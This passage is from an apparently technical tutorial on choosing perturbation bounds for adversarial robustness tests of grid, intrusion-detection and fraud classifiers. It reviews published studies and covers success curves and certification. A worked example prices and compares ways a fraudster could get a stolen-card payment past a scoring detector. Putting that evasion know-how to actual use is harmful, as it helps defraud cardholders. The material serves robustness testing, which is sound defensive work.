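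Afrin and Ardakanian altered readings in a simulated distribution grid, the local network that delivers power to customers, and the residual test missed most of them. This seems to contradict the 0.75 figure, but a shortage of meters may explain it. If there are only as many measurements as state variables, the estimator can fit any readings exactly and the residual is always zero. Distribution grids have few real-time meters, and operators fill the gaps with values inferred from past data, which are less precise and make a weaker check. The same ε could then be almost impossible to hide in one grid and easy to hide in another.

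An operator can add alarms that don't use the residual. Hoque and colleagues tested one that compares the estimated state with patterns of normal operation. On a 118-bus grid, with a target false alarm rate of 5%, it detected every simulated attack that shifted the state by at least 0.05 degrees per time step, but only 48% of those at 0.02 degrees. If the operator runs such an alarm, the bound has to limit how fast the attack shifts the state as well as how far.

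### The same attack on images and on a grid detector

In August 2026, a task force of the IEEE Power & Energy Society compared the effect of the fast gradient sign method on image classification and on a power-grid classifier that detects false data injection (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*). The method moves every feature by ε in one step, in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss. On images, the success rate climbed quickly as ε grew, while structural similarity, a score of how alike two images look, fell only slightly. Against the grid classifier, the residual grew steadily with ε and crossed the alarm threshold while the success rate was still low.

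The three-meter example shows why the residual grows. An attack that moves every reading up or down by ε has eight possible patterns. The six that mix ups and downs each trip the alarm at about ε = 0.015. The attack picks its pattern from the classifier's gradient, and there is no reason to expect that gradient to favour the two patterns that the alarm misses.

Zografopoulos and colleagues take the comparison from *Analysis of Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems*, a 2025 conference paper by Chen, Xu, Zheng and Lakshminarayana. Their discussion gives no ε values, success rates or alarm threshold, so it supports the direction of the result but not its size. The comparison shows that an attack designed for images is a poor test of a grid detector, and the low success rate before the alarm is weak evidence that the detector is robust. A single-step attack searches poorly,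 and Zografopoulos and colleagues add that other researchers have built attacks that respect the grid's physics and pass both the classifier and the residual test.

Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, found a similar pattern on two simulated grids. The residual test flagged every input they perturbed without regard to the physics, including those with only random noise added. Attacks that respect the physics can still be effective. They cite an earlier experiment in which one such attack lowered a random forest's score on a 14-bus grid from 0.97 to 0.33.

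When the input is already a false data injection, a third condition for success is that the perturbed input still misleads the operator about the state of the grid. A perturbation that hides the injection from the classifier may also cancel that effect. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a measure called the change of attack intensity, which is close to one if the original effect survives. Existing studies generally find that this measure falls as the success rate rises, so the success rate alone can overstate the danger.

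### Bounds in studies of grid classifiers

Early studies of grid classifiers mostly followed the reasoning of image researchers. Chen, Tan and Deka (2018), in *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?*, attacked a neural network that sorts voltage signals into normal supply, sags, impulses and distortion. With ε = 0.1 and 40% of each signal's values open to change, the attack reduced accuracy on the test signals from 97.5% to 67.5%.

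They say the change should be small so that an operator doesn't notice it. They show altered signals at a smaller setting, ε = 0.03 with 10% of the values changed, and argue that a technician would still classify the impulses and distortions correctly. They don't compare the bound with the meters' accuracy or with an alarm. Engineers commonly define a sag as a voltage drop of at least 10%. If the signals were in per unit and every value could change, ε = 0.1 could turn a normal supply into a real sag, and "sag" would then be the correct label.

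The 0.1 may not be the size of the change. The formula in the paper multiplies the gradient by ε. This makes ε a step size, so the change also depends on how steep the loss is. Under the fast gradient sign method, which the paper claims to follow, every value would move by exactly ε. The introduction also claims that over 70% of adversarial signals fooled the classifier, but gives no bound for that figure. With ε = 0.1 and 40% of the values changed, the misclassified share was 32.5%.

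The paper does this better in a second experiment, on forecasting a building's energy use, because it reports how far the inputs moved. At ε = 0.03, temperatures changed by an average of 1.07% and occupancy by 6.94%, and the forecast error rose from 5.29% to 31.55%. A building engineer can judge whether someone could falsify occupancy by 7% without having to interpret ε.

*Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis* (Niazazari and Livani, 2019) does give a physical reason for its bound. Its network uses voltage waveforms from three recorders on a simulated nine-bus grid to classify events as faults, the switching-on of a line or the switching-on of a capacitor bank. With voltages scaled to between 0 and 1 and an ℓ∞ bound of 0.07, perturbations computed on a substitute model fooled the original network 76% of the time. This is a share of all attacked inputs, but the clean accuracy was 99.5%, so it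 hardly differs from the attack success rate.

Niazazari and Livani state that the attacker chooses ε so that the residual test does not flag the data, and they warn that a larger ε makes detection more likely. But they plot success against ε without showing residuals or an alarm threshold, so a reader can't tell whether an ε of 0.07 would pass. There is reason to doubt that it would if the scaled range runs from the negative to the positive peak of the waveform, because 0.07 is then 14% of the peak voltage, far more than the 1% error that the standard for phasor measurement units allows in steady conditions. It is also unclear which residual test would apply, since conventional state estimation uses slower, steady-state readings and these waveforms have 20,000 samples per second.

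The same paper reports that attacks under the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms fooled the network less than 5% of the time. As in the pump example, this is probably because the bounds were small. Moving all 2,040 values of an input by 0.07 gives an ℓ2 size of 3.2 and an ℓ1 size of 143. If all three attacks used the same values of ε, as the comparison suggests, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks could hardly change the waveform.

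Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in their review, *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, that attacks on grid data are restricted by physical laws, the structure of the system and existing detectors, as well as by human inspection. Visual similarity might suit a waveform that a technician inspects, but it doesn't show whether the readings would pass the alarm's checks.

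### Industrial intrusion detectors

An intrusion detector in a power station or pipeline classifies network traffic, sensor readings and equipment logs as normal or as signs of an attack. An intruder who alters messages to fool the detector must keep them valid and still achieve the intended effect. A test that perturbs the detector's features directly can produce inputs that meet neither requirement.

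Islam and Shihavuddin acknowledge this limitation. On their main dataset, from a power-system testbed at Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, they used ℓ∞ bounds from 0.01 to 0.5 standard deviations. The bounds apply to principal components, a few combined features that capture most of the variation in the 128 original ones. Moving one component changes many original features together, including relay status flags and log counters that can't take fractional values. Islam and Shihavuddin call this attacker deliberately abstract and treat the results as an upper limit on what a real one could do. That limit holds only for attackers who stay within the bound, and one who can change many meters consistently might go well beyond 0.5 standard deviations without setting off an alarm.

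Their second dataset, from a gas pipeline's control system, shows how preprocessing can make such a bound meaningless. The original standardisation mapped every ordinary pressure reading to one value. In those units, even a bound of 0.01 could cover the whole ordinary pressure range. Taking the logarithm of the pressure and retuning the models raised the scores of six of the eight detectors by 0.17 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

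Hoque and colleagues divide traffic and grid readings into half-second windows and compute 34 features for each. Two of their attacks perturb these features directly and lowered the detector's macro-F1 to 0.67 and 0.34. Macro-F1 is the average over classes of a score that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. Without these perturbations, it was 0.96 on shuffled data and 0.88 in a stricter test on later data. Hoque and colleagues call both attacks infeasible as realistic manipulations of a grid and present them as worst cases.

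One reason is that the features depend on one another. They include the number of packets in a window, their average length and their total length. If a window contains 100 packets with an average length of 80 bytes, the total is 8,000 bytes. Raising all three features by 10% gives 110 packets, an average of 88 bytes and a total of 8,800 bytes. No traffic could produce that window, because 110 packets with an average length of 88 bytes total 9,680 bytes.

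A bound on features can also miss possible attacks. Many detectors read only packet headers, which record who sends what type of message and when, but the reported values are in the message body. An intruder who falsifies a value can leave every header feature unchanged, so the detector's features show a perturbation of size zero however large the false value is. On real traffic from substations, a header-based detector found 87% to 98% of the attacks that altered the pattern of communication, but only 11% to 35% of those that falsified values. Lowering ε could not have revealed this weakness. As with the collimator signals, the tester should apply the bound before preprocessing, here to the values and messages that the intruder can change.

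## Setting the bound for records and transactions

Loan applications and card payments must also follow rules, but these come from arithmetic, data formats and the attacker's circumstances instead of physics. A fraudster can change the amount of a payment and may be able to afford another stolen card, but cannot erase past payments. To turn such facts into a bound, a tester can mark the features that the attacker can change, write down the rules that every record must follow, put a price on each change and limit the total cost.

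### One payment, step by step

Suppose a fraudster uses a stolen card at 03:00 to buy a laptop for $800. The same card made two payments at 02:00, for $300 in total. The tester's notes on this record might look like this, with invented prices:

| Feature | Value | What the fraudster can do | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $800 | buy something cheaper | $0.50 per dollar |
| Time | 03:00 | wait | $5 per hour |
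| Country of the internet address | not the card's country | appear to be in another country | $2 |
| Card | stolen card | use another stolen card from the same country | $30 |
| Payments with this card in 24 hours | 3 | no direct control | – |
| Spending with this card in 24 hours | $1,100 | no direct control | – |
| Shop | electronics | nothing | – |

Each dollar cut from a purchase loses the fraudster $0.50, because stolen goods resell at half price. Waiting can also lose the fraudster money, because the card's owner may block the card in the meantime.

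*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) sorts the rules into four types: which features cannot change, the range of each feature, its type (continuous, whole number or category) and the relations between features. An attack may use a perturbation δ only if ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ satisfies every rule. A rule can refer to a feature's original value, such as "no earlier than 03:00". In the payment record, the main relation is that total spending over 24 hours equals earlier spending plus the current amount, so the attack should change the payment first and then recalculate the count and the total.

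Suppose the fraud classifier gives 2 points if the IP address and the card are from different countries, 2 if the payment comes before 06:00, 3 if the card has made at least three payments in 24 hours and 2 if it has spent more than $1,000. It blocks payments with 5 points or more. The original payment has 9.

| Change | Cost | Points left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| matching country, wait until 06:00 | $17 | 5 | blocked |
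| another card | $30 | 4 | accepted |
| matching country, wait until 06:00, spend $700 | $67 | 3 | accepted |
| wait 23 hours, until the earlier payments no longer count | $115 | 4 | accepted |

The cheapest successful change costs $30, so the attack succeeds on this record at any bound of $30 or more. An attack that perturbs the features directly might instead lower the payment count from 3 to 2 and change the country. This also leaves 4 points and is small under most norms, but the fraudster can't undo an earlier payment.

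The tester can start setting the bound from what the fraudster stands to gain. The laptop resells for $400, so a fraudster who spends more than that loses money. One who wants to keep at least three quarters of the resale value can spend at most $100, an eighth of the payment. The same share of an $80 payment gives a bound of $10. A fixed bound of $100 would be too loose for that payment, since the goods would resell for only $40.

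### Priced changes in fraud detection

Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, tested this kind of bound on real card payments. They interviewed fraud experts and set prices on a scale where the largest changes of every kind add up to 100:

| Change to the payment | Cost |
|---|---|
| network details | 3 |
| location | 4 |
| time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
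| amount, from 2% of the original to five times | up to 26 |
| new card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| completely different card | 49 |

Melo and colleagues kept about 34 million online payments from a payment network's data, 1.2% of them fraudulent, and trained boosted decision trees on the first ten weeks. The model used features that experts had designed for a production system, many of them totals and counts over time.

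The attack changed the raw payment and then updated these features to match. Some updates can be calculated exactly. If the payments on a card in the past hour total $1,200 and the attack lowers the current one from $100 to $50, the total becomes $1,150. Updates are harder to calculate when the attack changes the time of a payment, because different payments then fall within the window. Melo and colleagues estimated those updates with lookup tables and regression models, and dropped the features they could not estimate well.

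They first tried 500 random combinations of changes on each payment. As they loosened the cost limit, the success rate rose from about 20% to about 80%, levelling off well before the limit reached 100. The two card changes were especially effective, but they became available only at limits of 33 and 49, so a tester who stopped at 30 would miss both.

The 80% is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. A greedy search, which tries many values of every feature at each step and keeps the best change, beat random search at nearly all perturbation limits. Melo and colleagues left time changes out of that comparison because including them made the runs four times as long.

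They divide successful attacks by generated attacks but don't state whether those attacks included frauds the model already missed. The model caught 58% of fraud when it wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate payments. At that threshold, counting the missed 42% as successes would make the success rate at least 42% even if the attack changed nothing, and counting them as failures would cap it at 58%. The range of success rates, 20% to 80%, fits neither method, so they probably attacked only detected frauds, unless they used a different threshold.

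The limit also matters when the tester uses the attack to train a model. A model trained at a limit of 30 withstood small attacks better than models trained at looser limits. Models trained at 65 and 82 were about equally robust, in part because both limits allow the same kinds of change. All the adversarially trained models lost between 4% and 7% of their performance on unaltered payments, and the loss was largest at the loosest limits.

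### Success against the bound on four datasets

Simonetto and colleagues combined explicit rules with an ordinary ℓ2 bound. They tested five neural-network designs on each of four datasets: phishing web addresses, Lending Club loans, botnet network traffic and intensive-care patients. For the loans, they fixed the 19 features that the lender controls, kept the others between their minimum and maximum in the training data, and specified 10 relations between features. The botnet data had 360 rules. For example, an attacker could add connections but not remove them, and no packet could exceed 1,500 bytes.

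The CAA attack has two stages. The first is a form of projected gradient descent that penalises broken rules and halves its step size when progress stalls. After each step, it recalculates any feature that a formula determines. If this stage fails on a record, CAA runs a slower genetic search that repeatedly combines and mutates candidate records and keeps the best ones. A record that breaks a rule counts as a failed attack.

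The table gives robust accuracy for five of the 20 combinations of dataset and model. The figures cover only the class that an attacker would want to disguise or that matters most, such as phishing addresses or patients who died. Records that the model misclassified before the attack count as errors.

| Dataset and model | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
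| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 31.5% | 8.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Intensive care, RLN | 77.5% | 69.8% | 60.9% | 41.5% | 2.2% |
| Loans, STG | 66.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% | 38.5% | 48.9% |
| Botnet, RLN | 97.8% | 95.2% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At ε = 0.5, the attack success rate was about 90% (1 − 8.9/93.6) against the phishing model and about 19% against the loan model in the table. Simonetto and colleagues state that raising ε lowered robust accuracy in 16 of the 20 combinations. In their detailed results, robust accuracy fell between the smallest and largest bounds in 17, though some of the falls are tiny.

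In five combinations, robust accuracy rose when ε increased from 1 to 5, as it did for the loan model above. It rose because the search at ε = 5 missed perturbations that the attack had found at ε = 1. A larger allowed set is harder to search with the same number of iterations.

Too little search, rather than robustness, also explains why robust accuracy for the botnet model RLN stayed at 94.0% in the table from ε = 0.5 to ε = 5. When Simonetto and colleagues kept ε at 0.5 and raised the genetic search from 100 iterations to 1,000, robust accuracy fell to zero. More iterations of the gradient stage made no difference on the botnet data, where that stage never found a feasible adversarial example.

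The bounds are hard to interpret. Simonetto and colleagues chose the ℓ2 norm because it suits both numerical and categorical features. If the features run from 0 to 1 and each category has its own column, changing one category has an ℓ2 size of √2, or about 1.41. Bounds of up to 1 would then rule out every change of category. A bound of 5 would allow twelve such changes, or let 25 numerical features cross their whole range, so the rules would limit the attacker more than the bound does.

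### Rules mined from the data

Writing 360 rules by hand takes time and expert knowledge. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) uses software to find such rules in the training data. The CaFA attack perturbs a record and then uses a logic solver to move it to a nearby record that obeys the rules.

CaFA measures the size of a perturbation in two ways. One is the number of features changed, which the attack reduces by freezing the least useful feature and trying again. The other is the largest change to any ordered feature as a fraction of its range. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this the "standardized" ℓ∞ norm, although it uses min-max scaling rather than dividing by a standard deviation. They set its bound at 1/30, so a whole-number feature with a range of 20 can't change at all, because its smallest possible change is 1/20 of the range. The bound doesn't limit changes to categorical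 features.

In their main experiments, Ben-Tov and colleagues kept this bound fixed and varied the rules. They tested rule sets on data from a bank's marketing campaign, where the classifier predicts whether a client will buy a product. To check the rules, they measured how many genuine test records obeyed them and how many deliberately broken records violated them.

| Mined rules | Genuine records that obey | Broken records caught | Feasible attack success |
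|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% | about 78% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% | about 30% |

The success rate fell by almost 50 percentage points while ε stayed the same, so a report that gives ε but not the rules omits much of the bound. The 30% is also hard to interpret as a measure of danger. About 12% of genuine records break the larger set of rules, so the test may reject some altered records that could occur. On the other hand, the success rate covers all test records, including the 11% that the network got wrong before any attack.

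Mined rules can also forbid records that are unusual but possible. Even among the four trusted rules that Ben-Tov and colleagues used as a reference for the bank data, one requires students to be single and no older than 35. It holds for 99.8% of the records, but an attacker doesn't have to obey it, because a student can be married and 40. Another requires the outcome of the previous campaign to be "unknown" if nobody contacted the client. An attacker has to obey this one because it is a real rule of the database.

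Ben-Tov and colleagues checked feasibility directly by trying to edit 11 real phishing pages by hand to match the altered features. In one case, they lengthened the address by one character, used one fewer digit and added an email function in code that never runs. The page looked the same and evaded the detector. The best version of the attack worked on about 55% of the pages. Adding the mined rules did not improve on changing as few features as possible, because the software had missed subtle relations, such as those between the shares of different types of link. With so few pages, this is only weak evidence that a limit on the number of changes can replace some of the rules.

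### Setting the bound where success stops rising

In *TabAttackBench*, He and colleagues chose the bound from the results of five attacks on four models. For each combination of attack, model and dataset, they looked for the ε at which the success rate first stopped rising. They then took the most common value for each attack: 0.3 for the fast gradient sign method, its multi-step version (the basic iterative method) and projected gradient descent, and 1 for DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

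He and colleagues use this rule because a larger ε adds almost nothing once the curve is flat. The curves flatten at different points for different models and datasets, so they use one value per attack to keep the comparisons consistent. The rule makes sense for their question, which is how conspicuous each attack's changes are when the attack is close to full strength.

This rule doesn't make sense as a limit on a real attacker. An applicant can't misstate income by 30% of its range just because the classifier fails at that point. The rule also gives a more robust model a looser bound, since its curve flattens later, so the model is evaluated where most attacks already succeed. For the pump classifier, the rule would select an ℓ∞ bound at which almost every reading is vulnerable, regardless of how accurate the sensors are.

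The results support this objection. On datasets about income and criminal reoffending, the three attacks with a bound of 0.3 turned nearly all records into statistical outliers. On the income data, the Carlini–Wagner attack turned 14% to 34% of records into outliers, and DeepFool turned 20% to 46%. A bound that allowed only changes an applicant could plausibly claim would probably exclude many of the altered records that produced the high success rates.

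Where a curve flattens also depends on the attack's settings. Against one model on particle-physics data, the basic iterative method's success rate fell from 100% to about 40% as ε grew. The fall disappeared when He et al. reduced the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the iterations to 20. A rule based on the curve's shape can therefore choose a different bound for the same model when these settings change.

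Some of the reported distances are too large for a bound of 0.3. One dataset, on speech sounds, has five features, so a perturbation that moves each by at most 0.3 has an ℓ2 size of at most 0.67. The reported average ℓ2 distance for projected gradient descent against logistic regression is 1.27. Either the attack ran at a larger bound, perhaps the one chosen for that combination, or the distance is in other units.

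The success rate also counts records that the model got wrong before the attack. Logistic regression is 63.66% accurate on the Higgs particle-physics data, so its success rate is about 36% with no perturbation. That accuracy is just above the 60% below which He and colleagues consider a model too easily fooled to be worth testing.

This affects which attacks they judge effective, because they require a success rate above 65.9%, the highest that random noise achieved. To reach 65.9% against logistic regression on the Higgs data, an attack has to cause errors on only 46% of the records the model originally classified correctly. Against a neural network with 97.4% accuracy on breast-cancer data, it has to cause errors on 65% of such records.

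### Costs or norms

A limit on the attacker's cost takes into account whether a change is worth making, which a norm does not. It also handles single actions that alter several features. In the payment example, replacing the card changes the card, the payment count and the spending total, but the fraudster pays for it once. A norm would count all three changes or fail to account for the connection between them.

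A cost limit relies on prices that nobody knows precisely. Melo and colleagues based their prices on expert interviews and still call them illustrative. Prices also differ between attackers. If a fraudster pays $10 a month to disguise an internet address, the disguise costs ten cents per payment for 100 fraudulent payments that month, but $10 for a single payment.

The tester can remove part of this uncertainty by reporting success over a range of cost limits. Doubling every price has the same effect as halving the limit, so if all the prices are wrong by the same factor, the reader only has to look at a different point on the success curve. Errors in the relative prices are more serious. If another stolen card costs $80 instead of $30, the cheapest way to get the laptop payment accepted is the $67 combination of changes. The attack then no longer succeeds at a limit of $50, though it still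 does at $100. In Melo and colleagues' test, a new card number is one of the most effective changes and costs 33. If its true price were a third lower, it would fall within a limit of 30. The tester should therefore vary the price of each important action separately and state which prices alter the result.

Norm bounds don't require estimates of what each change costs the attacker, and standard software can run attacks under them, which makes the results easier to reproduce. But every norm implicitly assumes such costs. An ℓ1 bound on scaled features assumes that moving any feature across its full range costs the same, whether the feature is a payment's amount or the age of an account. An ℓ∞ bound assumes that changing a second feature is free once the attacker has changed the first. Experts' rough cost estimates are probably closer to the truth than either assumption.

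Norms are easier to defend when a person reviews the records and the attacker mainly wants to avoid notice. Simonetto and colleagues point to earlier work with a major bank in which manual checks could stop an attack. They also note that nobody had compared the proposed measures of imperceptibility with human judgements, and they chose the ℓ2 norm because it was the most established. A tester could show the reviewers records altered by different amounts and set the bound at the amount where they begin to question the records.

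If the tester has neither prices nor reviewers, the first two steps of the procedure still apply. The tester can hold constant the features that the attacker can't change, enforce the rules and limit the number of separate actions, with a maximum change for each. For the laptop payment, a fraudster who can replace the card needs one action, while one who can't needs three, provided that the tester limits the wait to a few hours.

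## Measuring success across a range of bounds

Noise estimates, alarm thresholds and prices are all uncertain, so a tester should measure attack success at several bounds around the justified one. The resulting curve also helps expose a faulty attack, because a larger bound can't lower worst-case success.

### From a grid of bounds to a curve

Suppose the engineer has 300 pump readings that the classifier labels correctly, and has justified an ℓ∞ bound of 0.075. A reasonable grid of bounds starts at half this value and doubles until the attack succeeds on every reading. Carlini and colleagues recommend increasing the bound that far even if no real attacker could make such large changes, because an attack that never reaches 100% success is probably faulty.

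The engineer can run a bounded attack on the same readings at every point of the grid, or run one minimum-norm attack and count the distances within each bound. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) describes a third option, searching for the smallest bound at which a bounded attack fools the classifier on each input. If the attack fails at 0.2 and succeeds at 0.4, the next attempt uses 0.3. Ten halvings narrow a range from 0 to 1 to a width of about 0.001. The search works only if an attack that fails at one bound also fails at every smaller one, which may not be true of a real attack.

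An altered input counts as a success only if it fools the classifier, meets the feasibility rules and sets off no alarm. Any other input counts as a failed attack and stays in the denominator. If 120 of the 300 altered readings fool the classifier but 30 of those are infeasible, the success rate is 90/300, or 30%, not 90/270. The attack should also follow the feasibility rules while it searches, since the tests on the CERN classifier showed that a check at the end can't recover feasible changes the attack has missed. For example, a minimum-norm attack may stop at an infeasible input when a feasible one lies slightly farther away.

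The 300 readings are a sample, so the measured rate has sampling error. For a success rate p on n independent inputs, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 90 successes in 300, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/300) = 0.052, so the rate is 30% plus or minus about 5 percentage points. Halving the margin requires four times as many inputs.

The engineer's results might look like this:

| ε | Successes out of 300 | Success rate | 95% interval |
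|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0375 | 4 | 1.3% | 0.5% to 3.4% |
| 0.075 | 9 | 3.0% | 1.6% to 5.6% |
| 0.15 | 25 | 8.3% | 5.7% to 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 90 | 30.0% | 25.1% to 35.4% |
| 0.6 | 251 | 83.7% | 79.1% to 87.4% |
| 1.2 | 300 | 100% | 98.7% to 100% |

These intervals use Wilson's formula because the simpler one is inaccurate near 0% and 100%. With no successes on 300 inputs, the simpler formula gives a margin of zero, although the true rate could be 1%. Both formulas assume independent inputs. If the 300 inputs are overlapping windows from five recordings, the real uncertainty is larger than either formula gives.

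Differences between points on the curve are more precise than you would expect from the points' separate intervals, because every point is measured on the same inputs. If a larger bound raises success on 300 inputs from 30% to 34% because 12 more inputs become vulnerable, the margin of error on that rise is about 2 percentage points. With two independent samples of 300, it would be more than 7.

### Lower and upper limits on the worst case

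A larger sample doesn't make up for a weak attack, so the measured curve is still only a lower limit on the worst-case error. Certified robustness gives an upper limit, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains.

A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the right label to an input and to everything within the bound around it. An input without a certificate may or may not be vulnerable, so the worst-case success rate can be no higher than the share of inputs without one. If an attack fools the classifier on 90 of the engineer's 300 readings and a verifier (software that looks for such proofs) certifies 180, the other 30 are undecided, and the worst-case success rate is between 30% and 40%.

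A stronger attack might find errors among the undecided inputs, and a tighter proof might certify some of them. The width of the gap alone doesn't show whether the attack is too weak or the proof is too loose.

If an attack changes an input's label at a distance of 0.12 and a verifier proves the input safe up to 0.08, the input is safe at ε = 0.05, vulnerable at 0.15 and undecided at 0.1. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) measures both distances for tree ensembles on nine datasets, most of them not images. Plotting the share of inputs successfully attacked within each ε and the share not proven safe at that ε gives two curves, and the true share of vulnerable inputs lies between them.

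Some verifiers leave no gap because, for a given range of inputs, they either find an adversarial example or prove that none exists. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) does this with mixed-integer programs, on networks that classify the state of a power system as safe or unsafe. Carlini and colleagues warn that verifying even a modestly sized neural network is often computationally intractable. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) instead verified tree ensembles that detect vehicle collisions, using a bound of 5% of the normalised range. It found that adding trees slightly improved the robustness of random forests but reduced that of boosted trees.

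*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) shows how hard it can be to interpret a gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority label. The larger the majority, the larger the perturbation that provably can't change that label. On HIKARI, a dataset of network traffic, accuracy under attack was up to 30 percentage points higher than certified accuracy.

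The paper plausibly attributes the gap to using only 200 noisy copies per input. For ordinary Gaussian noise, the certified ℓ2 distance is σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the noise's standard deviation, p is a lower confidence limit on the majority's share and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With the paper's σ of 0.25 and a confidence level of 99.9%, 200 unanimous copies certify a distance of 0.46, while 10,000 would certify 0.80.

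But the attack may also have been weak, since it used perturbations designed for a substitute model. Accuracy under attack also covers only inputs that the detector originally got right, while certified accuracy covers all inputs and counts refusals as errors. If the detector got 80% of clean inputs right and 90% of those withstood the attack, accuracy under attack would be 72% when measured over all inputs, and the gap would be 18 points smaller. The attack used an ℓ∞ bound and the certificate used an ℓ2 bound of the same numerical size, so the paper calls the comparison a consistency check rather than a proof.

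When the inputs, norm and bound match, accuracy under attack can't be lower than certified accuracy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses this to check its certificates for image classifiers. A lower value would mean the proof or the code contains an error.

Certificates for operational data can be very pessimistic, because a norm bound usually includes infeasible inputs. If the model mislabels even one infeasible record within the bound, the original input can't be certified. The upper limit on the attack success rate is still valid, but infeasible records can leave a gap between it and the measured rate that better attacks can't close.

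### Signs of a faulty attack

Carlini and colleagues list checks that can reveal a faulty attack. When an attack fails one of these checks, it has usually missed perturbations that would fool the classifier, so the classifier looks more robust than it is.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| success falls as the bound grows | the search misses changes it found at a smaller bound | smaller steps and more of them |
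| accuracy stays above chance at a very large bound | the attack isn't working | an attack with no bound |
| random noise succeeds where the attack fails | the search follows unhelpful gradients or gets stuck | an attack that doesn't use gradients |
| a single step does better than many | the steps are too large or the code is wrong | plotting the loss after each step |
| an attack without access to the gradients does better than one with it | the model's gradients hide the right direction | perturbations from a similar, undefended model |
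| doubling the iterations raises success | the search stopped too early | doubling again |

The requirement that success strictly increase with the bound is too demanding for tree ensembles and whole-number features, whose true success curves have flat stretches. In these cases, only a fall in success is a warning sign.

The check at very large bounds works because the attacker can make every record identical. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ bound of 0.5 lets the attacker set all features to 0.5. The classifier must then give every record the same label, so with two equally common classes it can be right at most half the time. But if 99% of payments are legitimate, a classifier that always answers "legitimate" is right 99% of the time. The tester should then measure accuracy on each class separately, because it must fall to zero on at least one of them.

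Feasibility rules can keep the success rate below 100% even when the attack works correctly. To distinguish this from a faulty attack, the tester can repeat the largest-bound test without the rules. If success still falls short of 100%, the attack is faulty. If it reaches 100%, either the rules protect the classifier or the search works poorly under them. The search was the problem for the botnet model whose robust accuracy stayed at 94% until the genetic search had ten times as many iterations.

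For the random-noise check, Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 random perturbations per input. For the pump classifier at ε = 0.3, moving each feature up or down by 0.3 at random gives an error of 2.8%. Keeping the most harmful of 10,000 such patterns for each reading raises the error to about 18%, and the best possible attack reaches 30.9%. If projected gradient descent reached only 15%, it would be faulty, because random noise does better.

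The check is much weaker when there are many features. If the weight were spread over 1,000 features instead of 25, the same random search would have a success rate of about 20%, while the best attack would reach almost 100%. A gradient attack with a 40% success rate would pass the check but still miss most of the vulnerable inputs.

Carlini and colleagues call their list of checks "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some completely ineffective defences to pass every check, and note that some of the strongest defences known at the time did not pass them all.

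### Success that fell as the bound grew

Lee and Myung (2022), in *Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event-based Data*, report a curve that fails the first check. They attacked networks that recognise objects in recordings from an event camera, which logs the time and position of each change in brightness instead of taking whole pictures. Their attack shifts the times of these events, and the bound is the largest shift allowed, as a fraction of the recording's length. The table compares a network that divides each recording into ten time bins with one that uses a single bin.

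| Largest shift | Success, ten bins | Success, one bin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.1% | 69.8% |
| 0.10 | 95.5% | 89.7% |
| 0.15 | 93.4% | 95.8% |
| 0.20 | 95.0% | 97.7% |
| 0.25 | 90.7% | 98.3% |

With 2,612 validation recordings, the sampling margin is about one point, too small to explain the fall from 95.5% to 90.7%. Lee and Myung attribute the fall to the bins. A small shift distorts the timing within a bin, but a large one can move an event to the same position in another bin. The camera repeated its movements during each recording, so the other bin may hold much the same information, and the shift would then change the network's input less than intended.

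Two results support this account. Success rose steadily for the network with one bin, where events have no other bin to move to. Lee and Myung also cut each recording in half and stretched the remaining half to full length, so the movements repeated half as often. The most effective bound against the ten-bin network then rose from 0.10 to 0.20.

Although a large shift can do less damage than a small one, a bound of 0.25 still allows shifts of 0.10, so worst-case success there is at least 95.5%. At 0.25, the attack missed perturbations that it had found at a smaller bound. It took only three steps, each half the size of the bound, so a single step moved events by 0.125, more than the width of a bin. Smaller steps would probably have recovered much of the lost success.

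A tester can also repair such a curve afterwards by counting an input as vulnerable at a given bound if any run at that bound or a smaller one succeeded. The same problem is likely wherever software sorts events into time windows, for example in fraud models that use the number of payments in the past 24 hours.

### Keeping search effort apart from the bound

For each attack, Dong and colleagues plot one curve of success against the bound and another of success against the number of iterations or queries at a fixed bound. If one model's accuracy falls to zero after 10 iterations and another's after 100, both have a worst-case accuracy of zero, and the second only takes more computing time to attack.

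Attacks generally need more search at larger bounds. If the tester uses 20 steps of 0.01 at every bound, the upper part of the curve will reflect the limit on steps rather than the classifier's robustness. At each bound, the tester should therefore keep doubling the number of steps until the success rate stops rising.

Carlini and colleagues argue that a limit on iterations doesn't belong in the threat model of an attacker who has a copy of the classifier, because hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 iterations but not 1,000. Queries to a live system, however, can be limited in practice. If a bank blocks a card after five declined payments, the tester should state that limit alongside the perturbation bound.

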